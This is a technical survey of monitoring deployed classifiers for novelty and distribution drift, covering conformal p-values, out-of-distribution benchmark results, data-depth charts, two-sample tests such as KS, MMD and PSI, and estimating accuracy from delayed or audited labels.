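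Novelty scores computed from a network's outputs can be low for strange inputs because the last layer multiplies the embedding by fixed weights. Ignoring any constant terms, an embedding five times as long in the same direction gives logit differences five times as large. With two classes, a difference of 1 becomes 5 and confidence rises from 73% to 99.3%, although the input may now be much further from anything in the training set.

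Familiar inputs can also have uncertain labels. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, so it is reasonable for the network to divide its confidence among them. Li and colleagues found that output scores ranked novel images above these familiar ones in only about 60% of pairs. In their tests of 14 networks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the output scores missed more than 60% of the novel ones on average.

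### From a score to a p-value

An energy of −2.1 means little by itself. A conformal p-value turns it into a statement about rank, using held-out reference data that played no part in training the network or fitting the score. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the formula

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

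where n is the number of reference cases. Suppose the invented classifier receives an input whose score is matched or exceeded by 64 of the 5,000 reference scores. Its p-value is 65/5,001, or about 0.013. With a cut-off of 0.01, the operator would not flag it.

If the new input comes from the same source as the reference cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it lands in the top 50 is 50/5,001, just under 1%. This holds for any score, even one that can't detect novelty. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) notes that ranking against held-out familiar data turns any of the usual scores into a test with a limited rate of false alarms. A better score catches more novel inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

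On a normal day, a cut-off of 0.01 flags about 10 of the 1,000 inputs. But that 1% is an average over possible reference sets. With a particular set of 5,000 cases, the long-run rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%, which means about 7 or 13 flags a day for as long as the operator keeps that set. The size of the reference set also limits how low a p-value can be. With 50 cases, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so a cut-off of 0.01 would never flag an input.

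The guarantee requires the reference cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Weekly and annual cycles violate this requirement, so the reference scores must account for weekday and season, like any other baseline.

The share of flags that are false depends on how common novel inputs are. On a day with no novel inputs, every flag is false. If a new class makes up 5% of 1,000 daily inputs, and the score flags 40% of that class and 1% of the familiar inputs, it flags about 20 novel inputs and 10 familiar ones, so a third of the flags are false.

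Operators who want to limit that fraction can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend for screening many inputs together. It sorts the day's m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags those k inputs, where α is the target for the average share of false flags. In a demonstration on a public data set about the Space Shuttle, with 1,000 reference cases and a target of 20%, 18% of the flags were false and the procedure caught 99% of the anomalies. For the invented classifier, a single novel input would need a p-value of 0.0001 or less to be flagged at a 10% target. The lowest possible value with 5,000 reference cases is 0.0002, so the procedure could not flag one novel input on its own, however strange, but it could flag two if both had that lowest value.

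Conformal p-values can also feed the running measure of evidence that Vovk and colleagues use to decide when to retrain.

### How the scores compare

OpenOOD is a public benchmark that tests novelty scores on the same networks and images. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. "Near" novel images resemble the familiar ones or are hard to detect, while "far" novel images, such as textures, are more obviously different. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports these results, in percent, for ResNets, a common type of image network.

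| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to the centre of all the training data from the distance to each class centre, which reduces the influence of directions that the classes share. ASH removes or rescales some activations before calculating the energy. Of these methods, ASH was the best on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10.

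Newer results have not produced a clear winner. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) repeats the ImageNet comparison on a Swin-T, a transformer network, where ASH averages 45%, worse than guessing, and maximum softmax averages 82%. The paper also introduces its own score and claims the best overall result for it. At a threshold that classifies 95% of one kind of input correctly, this score still misclassifies 39% of the other kind on average, compared with 52% for nearest neighbour and 58% for maximum softmax.

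How a network was trained also affects how well these scores detect novel inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 scores to 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently on ImageNet. Detection improved with accuracy up to about the standard version's 76%, then declined slightly. Some modern training methods pack the embeddings more tightly and narrow the range of logits, so novel and familiar inputs overlap more. An operator who switches to a more accurate network may therefore have a worse novelty monitor, and should test the monitor again.

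Tuning a score on known novel inputs can make it look much better than it is. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, trained detectors to separate familiar images from several sets of novel ones, then tested them on a set left out of training. On CIFAR-100, a linear detector scored 94.5% when its training had included other images from the test set's source, but 74.7% when it had not. A simple score not tuned on novel images reached 80.8%. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular data sets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation set did not cause this problem.

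Li and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that neither embedding distances nor output scores measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. In their view, the distances measure whether the network's features are unusual, and the output scores measure whether the network is uncertain between known classes. Larger networks, ensembles (groups of networks whose outputs are combined) and combinations of the two kinds of score did not remove the problem in their experiments. The example of a dog whose features in the network resemble a cat's is convincing, and it matters for monitoring because the network will misclassify every such dog.

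The objection is weaker if the operator can take embeddings from a different network. Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes generally helps. Zhang and colleagues found that features from DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels, were better than those of a conventional ImageNet classifier in all their comparisons. However, such a network may respond to differences that don't affect the deployed one.

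For the invented classifier, calculating both a nearest-neighbour distance and a maximum softmax score takes very little computation. If the operator flags an input when either score's p-value is at most 0.005, the overall false-flag rate still cannot exceed 1%.

### Data depth on CIFAR-10

Malinovskaya and colleagues monitored embeddings with data depth, which measures how central a point is within a cloud of reference points. They compared four definitions:

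- The Mahalanobis depth is 1/(1 + d²), where d is the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of the cloud.
- To find the halfspace depth, draw a flat boundary through the point and count the share of reference points on one side of it. The depth is the smallest share that any such boundary gives.
- The projection depth looks at the cloud from every direction, and finds the one in which the point lies furthest from the median relative to the typical spread. If that relative distance is O, the depth is 1/(1 + O). An asymmetric version allows for clouds that spread further on one side.
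- The simplicial depth is the share of simplices with reference points as corners (triangles, in two dimensions) that contain the point. Its cost grows so fast with the number of dimensions that they calculated it only for embeddings of three numbers. It is also zero everywhere outside the cloud, so it cannot tell a slightly unusual point from an extremely unusual one.

The rank chart compares each new embedding with reference embeddings of the class the network predicted. The statistic r is the share of those reference points whose depth is no greater than the new point's depth, and the chart signals when r is at most 5%. r is calculated almost like a conformal p-value, but without the ones added to the numerator and denominator. The important difference is that the reference points came from the training set.

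The main experiment used a convolutional network trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with embeddings of 16 numbers. It classified 90.43% of the 10,000 test images correctly. As novel inputs, Malinovskaya and colleagues used 400 images from CIFAR-100, 100 each of kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets. They built each class's reference from the correctly classified training images with the highest softmax scores, and later repeated the experiment with randomly chosen ones. The ranges below show the percentage of images that triggered a signal across the different depth measures.

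| Reference images per class | All unchanged test images | Correctly classified | Misclassified | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 most confident | 47–54 | 42–49 | 96–98 | 89–93 |
| 3,000 most confident | 39–46 | 33–40 | 92–95 | 84–90 |
| 4,000 most confident | 30–37 | 25–32 | 83–91 | 73–83 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 random | 18–23 | not reported | not reported | 58–65 |

Charts with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% signalled on 30–54% of images from an unchanged source and 73–93% of novel images. They would have caught fewer novel images if their true false-alarm rate had been 5%. Methods based on the softmax output did about as well. With 4,000 reference images, a Mahalanobis distance computed from that output signalled on 33% of images from the unchanged source and 79% of novel ones, compared with 31% and 79% for the best depth chart.

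Malinovskaya and colleagues suggest two causes for the excess signals. First, the chart flags misclassified images as anomalies. These made up almost a tenth of the test set, and the chart signalled on 91.58% of them on average. Second, the test images vary more than the reference images. They recommend using the images the network classifies most confidently as the reference when sensitivity matters most, and randomly chosen images when avoiding false alarms matters most.

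A reference made up of easy cases makes ordinary cases look novel, and a rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests how much this contributes. Each class has 5,000 training images, so the 2,000 most confident are the top 40%. If depth ranked images exactly as softmax does, and test images were like training images, the chart would accept only the top 38% and signal on the other 62%. With references of 3,000 and 4,000 images, it would signal on 43% and 24%. The observed rates also fall as the reference grows, but less steeply.

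That cannot explain why the random reference still gave 18–23%, and neither can misclassification alone. Even if the chart signalled on every misclassified image and on 5% of the others, it would signal on about 14% of all images. The rest probably comes from using training images as the reference, because the network may place them closer together than new images of the same class. Held-out reference images would avoid this. They should include misclassified images too, since the network also makes errors in normal operation.

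The method did much worse in a second experiment, on text. A network sorted questions into four categories, and the novel questions came from two others. With the largest reference, the charts signalled on 32–37% of unchanged questions and 30–42% of novel ones, so they hardly distinguished the two. Malinovskaya and colleagues explain that the network had learned the same features for both. In a third experiment, with sonar signals, most charts signalled on all 30 novel cases, but the novel cases were artificial and the unchanged test set had only 38 cases.

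### Whether novelty indicates error

The CIFAR-10 results support a link between novelty scores and errors. With 4,000 reference images and an asymmetric projection depth, the chart signalled on 84% of misclassified test images and 26% of correctly classified ones. About 25% of the images with a signal were misclassified, compared with about 2% of those without. But none of the test images came from a different source, and the reference images were the ones the network was most confident about, so some connection with errors was built in.

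In the experiment with questions, the charts detected errors better than novelty. With the largest reference set, they signalled on 61–72% of misclassified questions, about twice the rate for novel ones. An operator who saw more signals could not have told whether a new kind of question had appeared or the familiar questions had become harder.

A network can also classify novel inputs correctly. Zhang and colleagues added blurred, stylised and newly collected images of the familiar ImageNet classes to the familiar test set, and counted a flag on any of them as a mistake. This lowered the AUROC of most scores on near novelty by more than ten points. But the network's accuracy was only 54% on this mixed set, down from 76% on the ordinary images, so many of the flags counted as mistakes would have warned an operator of real errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) aims to separate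 correctly classified familiar inputs from both misclassified and novel ones, which is closer to what an operator needs.

A novelty score does not show which kind of change has occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares scores for several altered and unfamiliar image sets on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Images of butterflies and handwritten digits scored as more novel than ordinary images, but flipped images and images with small changes designed to cause errors scored close to ordinary ones, so the size of a score is a poor guide to how much a change harms the network's accuracy.

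Many errors occur on inputs that are not novel. The invented classifier makes about 100 errors on a normal day, and a cut-off of 0.01 flags about ten inputs. Even if all ten were errors, the other 90 or so would go unflagged. Concept drift can add such errors without changing any novelty score.

Scoring inputs one at a time can also miss a harmful change in their mix. Members of group B make up a fifth of the reference data, so most get unremarkable p-values. If the group grows to half of all cases, accuracy falls to 82.5%, but each new member looks no more unusual than before. If the monitor flags groups A and B at the same rate, the operator will still see about ten flags a day, and only a comparison of whole batches can reveal the change.

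## Testing whether a batch of inputs has changed

A batch can differ from the reference data even when every input in it looks ordinary. For example, group B's share of the invented classifier's cases might grow. Testing a batch also combines weak evidence from many inputs. Suppose a worn sensor doubles the share of inputs with a conformal p-value of 0.01 or less, from 1% to 2%. One such input is weak evidence of a change. But a day of 1,000 cases usually includes only about 10 of them, and 20 or more would occur by chance on only about 0.3% of days.

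An operator who knew that group B would grow could count its members. A two-sample test can also detect changes that nobody predicted. It compares the batch with the reference data and gives a p-value for the null hypothesis that both come from the same distribution. The operator has to choose which numbers to compare, which test to apply and, if there are several numbers per case, how to combine the results.

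### Which numbers to compare

Raw features work well for a table with a few dozen meaningful columns, but less well for images, because moving an object slightly changes thousands of pixels without changing what the picture shows. Embeddings condense an image into a few hundred numbers, and the network's outputs condense it further, to one number per class.

Condensing the inputs can hide a shift. If a change affects only features that the network ignores, the network's outputs stay the same and a test on them will not detect the change. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are easy to construct, but expect them to be rare unless someone is deliberately trying to evade the monitor.

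### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one number per case. For every value z, it takes the share of reference cases at or below z and the share of new cases at or below z. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max_z |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|.

With n reference cases and m new ones, the gap is significant at level α if, to a good approximation for large samples,

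D > √(−½ ln(α/2)) × √((n + m)/(nm)).

At the 5% level, the first factor is 1.358. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the second is 0.0447, so the gap must exceed their product, about 0.061, to be significant.

Testing several numbers separately creates more chances of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 40% of unchanged batches. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of ten outputs must reach 0.5%. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% however the outputs depend on one another. The required gap rises only slowly with the number of tests:

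| Cases on each side | One number | Ten outputs | An embedding of 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | 0.245 | 0.315 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.100 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

The operator of the invented classifier might test its confidence, the higher of its two scores. For a day's 1,000 cases and the 5,000 reference cases, the test raises an alarm if the gap reaches 0.047. Suppose confidence is at most 0.9 for 70% of group B and 20% of group A, and that the two groups differ most at this value. In the reference data, 30% of cases are at or below 0.9. If group B grows to half of all cases, the share rises to 45%, a gap of 0.15. If group A grows to 95%, the share falls to 22.5%, a gap of 0.075. The test will almost certainly raise an alarm in the first scenario, where accuracy falls to 82.5%, and very probably in the second, even though accuracy rises to 93.8%.

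These thresholds apply only if the cases are independent. If the day's 1,000 cases came from 250 customers with four nearly identical cases each, the batch would carry about as much information as 250 independent cases, and the required gap would be 0.088 instead of 0.047. The thresholds also apply to a single comparison, so an operator who repeats the test every day needs a further correction.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

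Testing each number separately can miss a change in how the numbers go together. Incomes and loan sizes might each keep the same distribution while large loans start going to people with low incomes. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once, using a measure of similarity between two cases such as

κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ),

which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for distant ones. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between cases in the pooled data. The statistic is

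MMD² = (average similarity within the reference data) + (average similarity within the batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. When both sets come from the same distribution, the averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero.

A permutation test determines whether 0.12 is unusually large. The operator pools the old and new cases, randomly divides them into two sets of the original sizes, and recalculates the statistic. If the operator does this 999 times, the p-value is (1 + b)/1,000, where b is the number of random divisions that give a value of at least 0.12. This works because, if nothing has changed, the division into old and new cases is as arbitrary as any other.

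The calculation becomes slow for large samples. Pooling 1,000 cases from each side gives about two million pairs, and pooling 10,000 gives about 200 million. MMD also loses power when each case consists of many numbers. Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, make the same criticism of tests on high-dimensional inputs in general.

### A classifier that separates old from new

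Another method is to train a second network, known as a domain classifier, to tell reference cases from new ones. The operator trains it on half of each set and tests it on the other half. If the inputs have not changed, it should do no better than chance. With 500 reference and 500 new cases in the test half, it must classify at least 527 correctly to be significantly better than chance at the 5% level.

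If group B grows to half of the invented classifier's cases, the domain classifier does best by labeling every member of group B new and every member of group A old. It will be right about 65% of the time, well above the threshold. But the domain classifier must learn this rule from the training half, which leaves fewer cases for the test.

The domain classifier can also rank cases by how typical they are of the new data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having a person label the most typical cases and checking the deployed network's answers against those labels. In their experiments, labeling only 0.1% to 1% of the cases was enough to approximate the network's accuracy well.

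For the invented classifier, this check would tell the harmful shift from the benign one. After the harmful shift, the most unusual cases would come mostly from group B, and the network would be right on about 70% of them. After the benign shift, they would come mostly from group A, and it would be right on about 95%. But the 70% figure greatly exaggerates the damage, because overall accuracy after the harmful shift is still 82.5%. Selecting the most unusual cases is a sensible way to investigate a shift, but a random sample gives a better estimate of accuracy.

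### The population stability index

Banks that monitor credit-scoring models commonly use the population stability index (PSI). The operator divides a variable into categories, often ten, and compares each category's share of the reference data, r_j, with its share of the new batch, p_j:

PSI = Σ_j (p_j − r_j) ln(p_j/r_j).

By custom, analysts take no action when the PSI is below 0.10, investigate when it is from 0.10 to 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model when it is higher. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and the cut-offs to a 1994 book by Lewis. They point out that Lewis did not connect the cut-offs to a defined size of change or to sampling variation. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, found that analysts used the cut-offs without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed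 changes.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million data sets for each of several sample sizes. With ten equal categories and only 50 cases, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of data sets even though nothing had changed. They then introduced a moderate shift with a true PSI of 0.1. The index reached 0.25 in 55% of data sets with 50 cases, but in only 0.03% with 500 cases. They regard the second figure as a failure to detect a real change, which seems too harsh because a true value of 0.1 is well below the 0.25 cut-off. Still, the simulations show that the same shift can lead to opposite decisions depending on the sample size.

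A PSI threshold can instead be calculated from the sample size and the number of categories. If nothing has changed and the reference shares are known exactly, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are categories. For ten categories, the 5% threshold is a PSI of about 0.17 with 100 cases, 0.017 with 1,000 and 0.00017 with 100,000. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) also discusses thresholds that fall as the sample size grows and rise with the number of categories.

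The usual cut-offs can also be a poor guide to whether a change has harmed accuracy. If group B grows from 20% to 30% of the invented classifier's cases, the PSI calculated from the two groups is only 0.05, so no action seems necessary, but accuracy falls to 87.5% and the classifier makes 25 more errors a day. If group A grows to 95% instead, accuracy rises, but the PSI is 0.23, close to the cut-off for rebuilding the network.

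### Reporting the size of a change

With enough cases, a test will detect changes too small to matter. With 100,000 cases in each sample, a KS gap of only about 0.006 is statistically significant. If group B grew from 20% to 21%, a variable that separated the groups perfectly would show a gap of about 0.01, with a p-value of roughly 0.0001. At the invented classifier's error rates, that change would lower accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point.

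The p-value alone would make this change look alarming, so the operator should also report its size. In this example, group B's share rose by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.35. The KS gap, the PSI (0.0006 here) and the accuracy of a domain classifier also measure the size of a change, and unlike a p-value they do not become more extreme just because the batch is larger. The PSI is useful here even without its traditional cut-offs.

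Another remedy is to change the null hypothesis. Potgieter and colleagues test whether any category's share has moved by more than a chosen amount, using a statistic closely related to the PSI. For the invented classifier, the operator can set that amount from the accuracy tolerance. Each percentage point that group B gains lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point, so a two-point tolerance allows its share to rise from 20% to 28%. The alarm would then go off when a day's inputs included more than about 303 members of group B, compared with about 221 if the operator tested for any increase. This calculation works only while accuracy within each group stays the same. It also requires knowing which groups matter, whereas a general two-sample test does not.

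### Failing Loudly

*Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser and colleagues, is the best-known comparison of these methods. They simulated shifts in two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Some shifts added noise to the images or rotated, displaced and enlarged them. Others removed images of one class, kept only one class, or made small changes designed to fool the classifier. For most shifts, they altered 10%, 50% or all of the affected images. They compared held-out reference images with between 10 and 10,000 shifted ones, at the 5% significance level, and repeated each test on five random splits of the data.

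The table gives the percentage of shifts that each combination detected. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Only the compressing part matters here, and its weights were random.

| Numbers compared | Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS, Bonferroni | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| 32 principal components | KS, Bonferroni | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
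| Untrained autoencoder | KS, Bonferroni | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Softmax outputs | KS, Bonferroni | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Predicted classes | Chi-square | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Softmax outputs | MMD | 16 | 35 | 50 | not run |

Testing each of the classifier's softmax outputs separately worked best overall. Rabanser and colleagues took the idea from earlier work on label shift, which showed that a change in class proportions alters the distribution of the outputs as long as the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. They were surprised that the method also detected other kinds of shift.

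The outputs' advantage could come partly from the Bonferroni correction, which is milder for ten outputs than for thousands of pixels. But the difference is small. With 1,000 cases on each side, the required gap is 0.077 for ten outputs, 0.085 for 32 principal components and 0.108 for 3,072 pixel values. Most of the advantage probably comes from training, which makes the outputs respond to the features that distinguish the classes. Many of the simulated shifts altered those features or the class proportions. Keeping only the predicted class lost most of this advantage, because a fall in confidence from 99% to 70% leaves the prediction unchanged.

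Detection rates behind these averages varied widely between shifts. When only zeros remained and some of them were distorted, the softmax test detected the shift every time with 20 images. When zeros were removed, it detected the shift in 7% of tests with 200 images and 70% with 10,000. It detected the weakest noise in 10% of tests with 10,000 images. Across all kinds of shift, tests with 100 images detected the change 25% of the time when 10% of the images were altered and 64% of the time when all were.

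Some of the detected shifts did no harm. In one experiment, the reference set contained photographs of 100 objects from one side, and the new set showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier remained as accurate as before. The methods even found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which researchers generally assume to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. A KS test gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, although the difference hardly affects accuracy.

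### Newer comparisons

Later results do not always favour the outputs. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* tested two networks for chest radiographs under 30 artificial changes, such as blur, rotation and altered brightness. An MMD test with 200 images on each side raised an alarm in 97% of cases when it compared embeddings reduced to 64 numbers, but in only 52% when it compared five outputs. Both tests had false-alarm rates between 3% and 7% on unchanged images.

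This conflicts less with *Failing Loudly* than it seems to. In that paper, too, MMD worked better on the autoencoder's numbers than on the outputs, and the outputs worked best only when each was tested separately with a KS test. The radiograph networks' five outputs also rose and fell together so closely that they contained little more information than a single number.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested shift-detection methods from three open-source libraries. They trained networks to recognise scenes in aerial photographs from one collection, then ran them on photographs from two others. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on one of the new collections. They tested embeddings in batches of 16, 32 and 64 images, and detection generally improved with batch size. The Cramér–von Mises test,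 which adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap, detected most of the shifted batches even with only 16 images in each. A test based on the Hellinger distance needed larger batches. They calculated the detection rate only on shifted batches, so a method that raised an alarm on every batch would get a perfect score.

On the same shift, novelty scores for single images ranked a new photograph above a familiar one in 71–77% of pairs. A rough calculation shows why batches help. If the scores of familiar and new images are normally distributed with the same spread, ranking 73% of pairs correctly corresponds to a KS gap of about 0.33. With a large reference set, a gap must be about that large to be significant in a batch of 16, but only 0.17 in a batch of 64.

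An ordinary two-sample test also cannot tell a new class from a change in the familiar ones. To separate the two, Shang and colleagues remove a fixed percentage of the most distant cases from the comparison. They attribute the shift to a new class if the remaining cases match the reference data, and to concept drift otherwise. The method works only if the new class is small enough to fall within the removed percentage.

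Operators can apply the same tests to text by turning each document into an embedding and comparing batches of embeddings with MMD, though Rabanser and colleagues left language as an open question. The earlier data-depth experiment suggests that these tests could miss a change, since the network's embeddings hardly distinguished new kinds of question from familiar ones. A larger batch helps only if the embeddings of new and familiar text differ at least slightly.

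### Whether drift predicts a loss of accuracy

The main objection to all these tests is that drift correlates only weakly with loss of accuracy. Leest and colleagues make this point, citing two studies of how engineers monitor models, one of them their own. Experiments that measured both drift and accuracy provide more direct evidence.

Some of the evidence comes from systems in use. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (2022) found no association between drift in features or predictions and the accuracy of forecasts. Performance did not change even on the day with the largest shift in predictions. But the models performed well throughout, so there was little decline to predict. *McUDI* (2024) examined data used to predict failures of computing jobs and disks. On the job data, a KS test detected 90% of the batches labelled as drifting, but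 on both data sets it also raised an alarm on nearly all the batches not labelled as drifting. The number of features that had changed was no better a guide to drift.

Hospital data show a similar pattern. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, a test that combined image features with the classifier's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, while the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients, however, scores for individual diseases were more sensitive to the change than the average was.

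With images, researchers can create many shifts and measure accuracy after each. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) compared altered sets of CIFAR-10 images. Two sets were almost equally distant from the original images, at 87.6 and 88.4, but the network classified 66.5% of one correctly and 47.7% of the other.

However, *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (2023) cites image experiments in which accuracy fell as the Fréchet distance grew, and uses the same distance to compare text-search models. The Fréchet distance measures how far apart the means and covariances of two sets of embeddings are.

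*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers used artificially altered images to fit a line relating distance to lost accuracy in networks trained on ImageNet. On other artificial alterations, the Fréchet distance predicted accuracy with an average error of 3.9 percentage points, while assuming no loss gave an error of 33 points. Predictions were much worse for natural shifts, such as sketches and video frames. MMD was off by about 10 points, and domain classifiers did not significantly improve on the 23-point error of assuming no loss. A distance can therefore predict accuracy well for shifts like those used to calibrate it and poorly for others, and an operator rarely knows in advance which kind will occur.

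The radiograph study shows most clearly that detecting a shift and detecting harm are separate tasks. The researchers moved the embeddings in directions that the last layer ignores, which left all 18 outputs unchanged. The embedding test raised an alarm in all six trials, and the output test in none. The researchers also checked how well each drift measure predicted the rise in the Brier score under image changes it had not been calibrated on. The shift in average predicted probability had about half the error of a guess based on the average rise, while the embedding measures were no better than that guess. For predicting the loss of AUROC, however, the embedding MMD did best, and the shift in average probability was worse than guessing. Output measures are therefore not always better, even for an operator who cares only about harm. The study's main limitations are its artificial shifts and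 the modest quality of its two networks, although two further networks gave similar results in the trials with unchanged outputs.

The best reply to the objection is that drift tests can be run early and need no labels. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns systems that make risk decisions, describes them as available almost in real time. Kore and colleagues recommend using them to decide when to measure performance again. But a test needs enough cases before it can detect a change. In one experiment by Kore and colleagues, 4,000 images in each of the two samples were enough to detect a 40% increase in the proportion of men, but with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 images.

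A test that predicts harm poorly can still save money if an operator orders extra audits only after it raises an alarm. Suppose harmful input shifts begin in 2% of weeks, and a weekly test detects 90% of them but also raises an alarm in 20% of other weeks. Only about 8% of alarms then come from harmful shifts. But the operator pays for extra audits in about 11 weeks a year instead of 52, and still promptly checks 90% of harmful shifts. The regular 50 audits a day must continue, to catch concept drift.

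## Measuring accuracy from labels

Input tests cannot detect concept drift, so the operator still needs correct answers, or labels, for some recent cases. Labels can come from outcomes that arrive later, people who audit cases, users who correct mistakes, or a second model that judges the output. Every source misses some cases or gets some answers wrong, and if these gaps or errors change, measured accuracy can change even though the network performs as before.

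### Where labels come from

The hypothetical classifier's outcomes arrive 30 days after its predictions, so it makes 30,000 predictions between a change and the first outcome that reflects it. If concept drift has lowered accuracy from 90% to 85.2%, about 4,440 of those predictions will be wrong instead of 3,000.

The delay often varies between cases, and the labels that come early are then a biased sample. Suppose 100 of the classifier's 1,000 daily cases are frauds, and its 100 errors consist of 20 missed frauds and 80 honest transactions flagged as fraud. Many frauds come to light within days, but a transaction counts as honest only after 30 days without a complaint. All the cases labeled in the first week are therefore frauds, and the classifier's accuracy on them is about 80%, although its accuracy on all cases is 90%. Leest and colleagues describe a similar delay for customers who leave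 a service, since only a period of inactivity confirms that they have left. To avoid the bias, the operator can group cases by prediction date and measure each day's accuracy only once all its cases have labels.

Leest and colleagues also distinguish the true outcome from the value that the data pipeline records. If the pipeline lost every fraud report, all 160 transactions that the classifier flagged would be counted as false alarms, and the 20 frauds it missed would be counted as correct answers. Measured accuracy would fall to 84% although only the recorded labels had changed.

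Audits are faster, but auditors make mistakes too. If they get 5% of cases wrong, whether or not the network was right, they will agree with a 90% accurate two-class network on 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% of cases. That does little harm if the same auditors labelled the reference data, because a fall in accuracy to 85.2% would still lower agreement to 81.7%. But new auditors who get 10% wrong would lower agreement to 82% with no change in the network. Mixing a few cases with settled answers into each week's audit lets the operator notice the change in auditor error. Auditors should decide before they see the network's answer, which might influence them.

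User corrections take almost no effort to collect, but users correct only the mistakes they notice and care about. If they report one error in ten, the classifier's 100 daily errors produce 10 reports, and an operator who counted every unreported output as correct would put accuracy at 99%. If a more prominent feedback button then raised the reporting rate to 15%, errors would seem to grow by half. A sudden rise in reports is a good reason to order audits, and the reports supply examples of new mistakes. But the operator cannot calculate accuracy from them without knowing what share of errors users report, and measuring that share requires a random audit.

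### Choosing which cases to audit

The simplest audit draws cases at random. At 90% accuracy, a day's 50 labels have a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, and a week's 350 have one of 1.6 points. Every case has the same chance of selection, so the plain average is an unbiased estimate. (The monitoring plan has already settled how many labels a given fall requires.)

A stratified audit fixes the number of labels from each group. If the auditors label 25 cases a day from group A and 25 from group B, they learn much more about group B than they would from a random audit. But the plain average accuracy over these labels is (95% + 70%)/2 = 82.5%, the same figure that the harmful shift would produce if group B grew to half of all cases. The operator has to weight each group's accuracy by its share of the traffic, which gives 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%.

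These shares must be current. If group B grows to half of all cases and the operator keeps the old weights, the estimate will stay at 90% while true accuracy falls to 82.5%.

For a given number of labels, the estimate is most precise when the auditors sample each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. For the invented classifier, about 17 of the 50 labels should come from group B. This lowers the standard error for a week from 1.6 to 1.4 points, the same improvement as labelling 445 random cases instead of 350.

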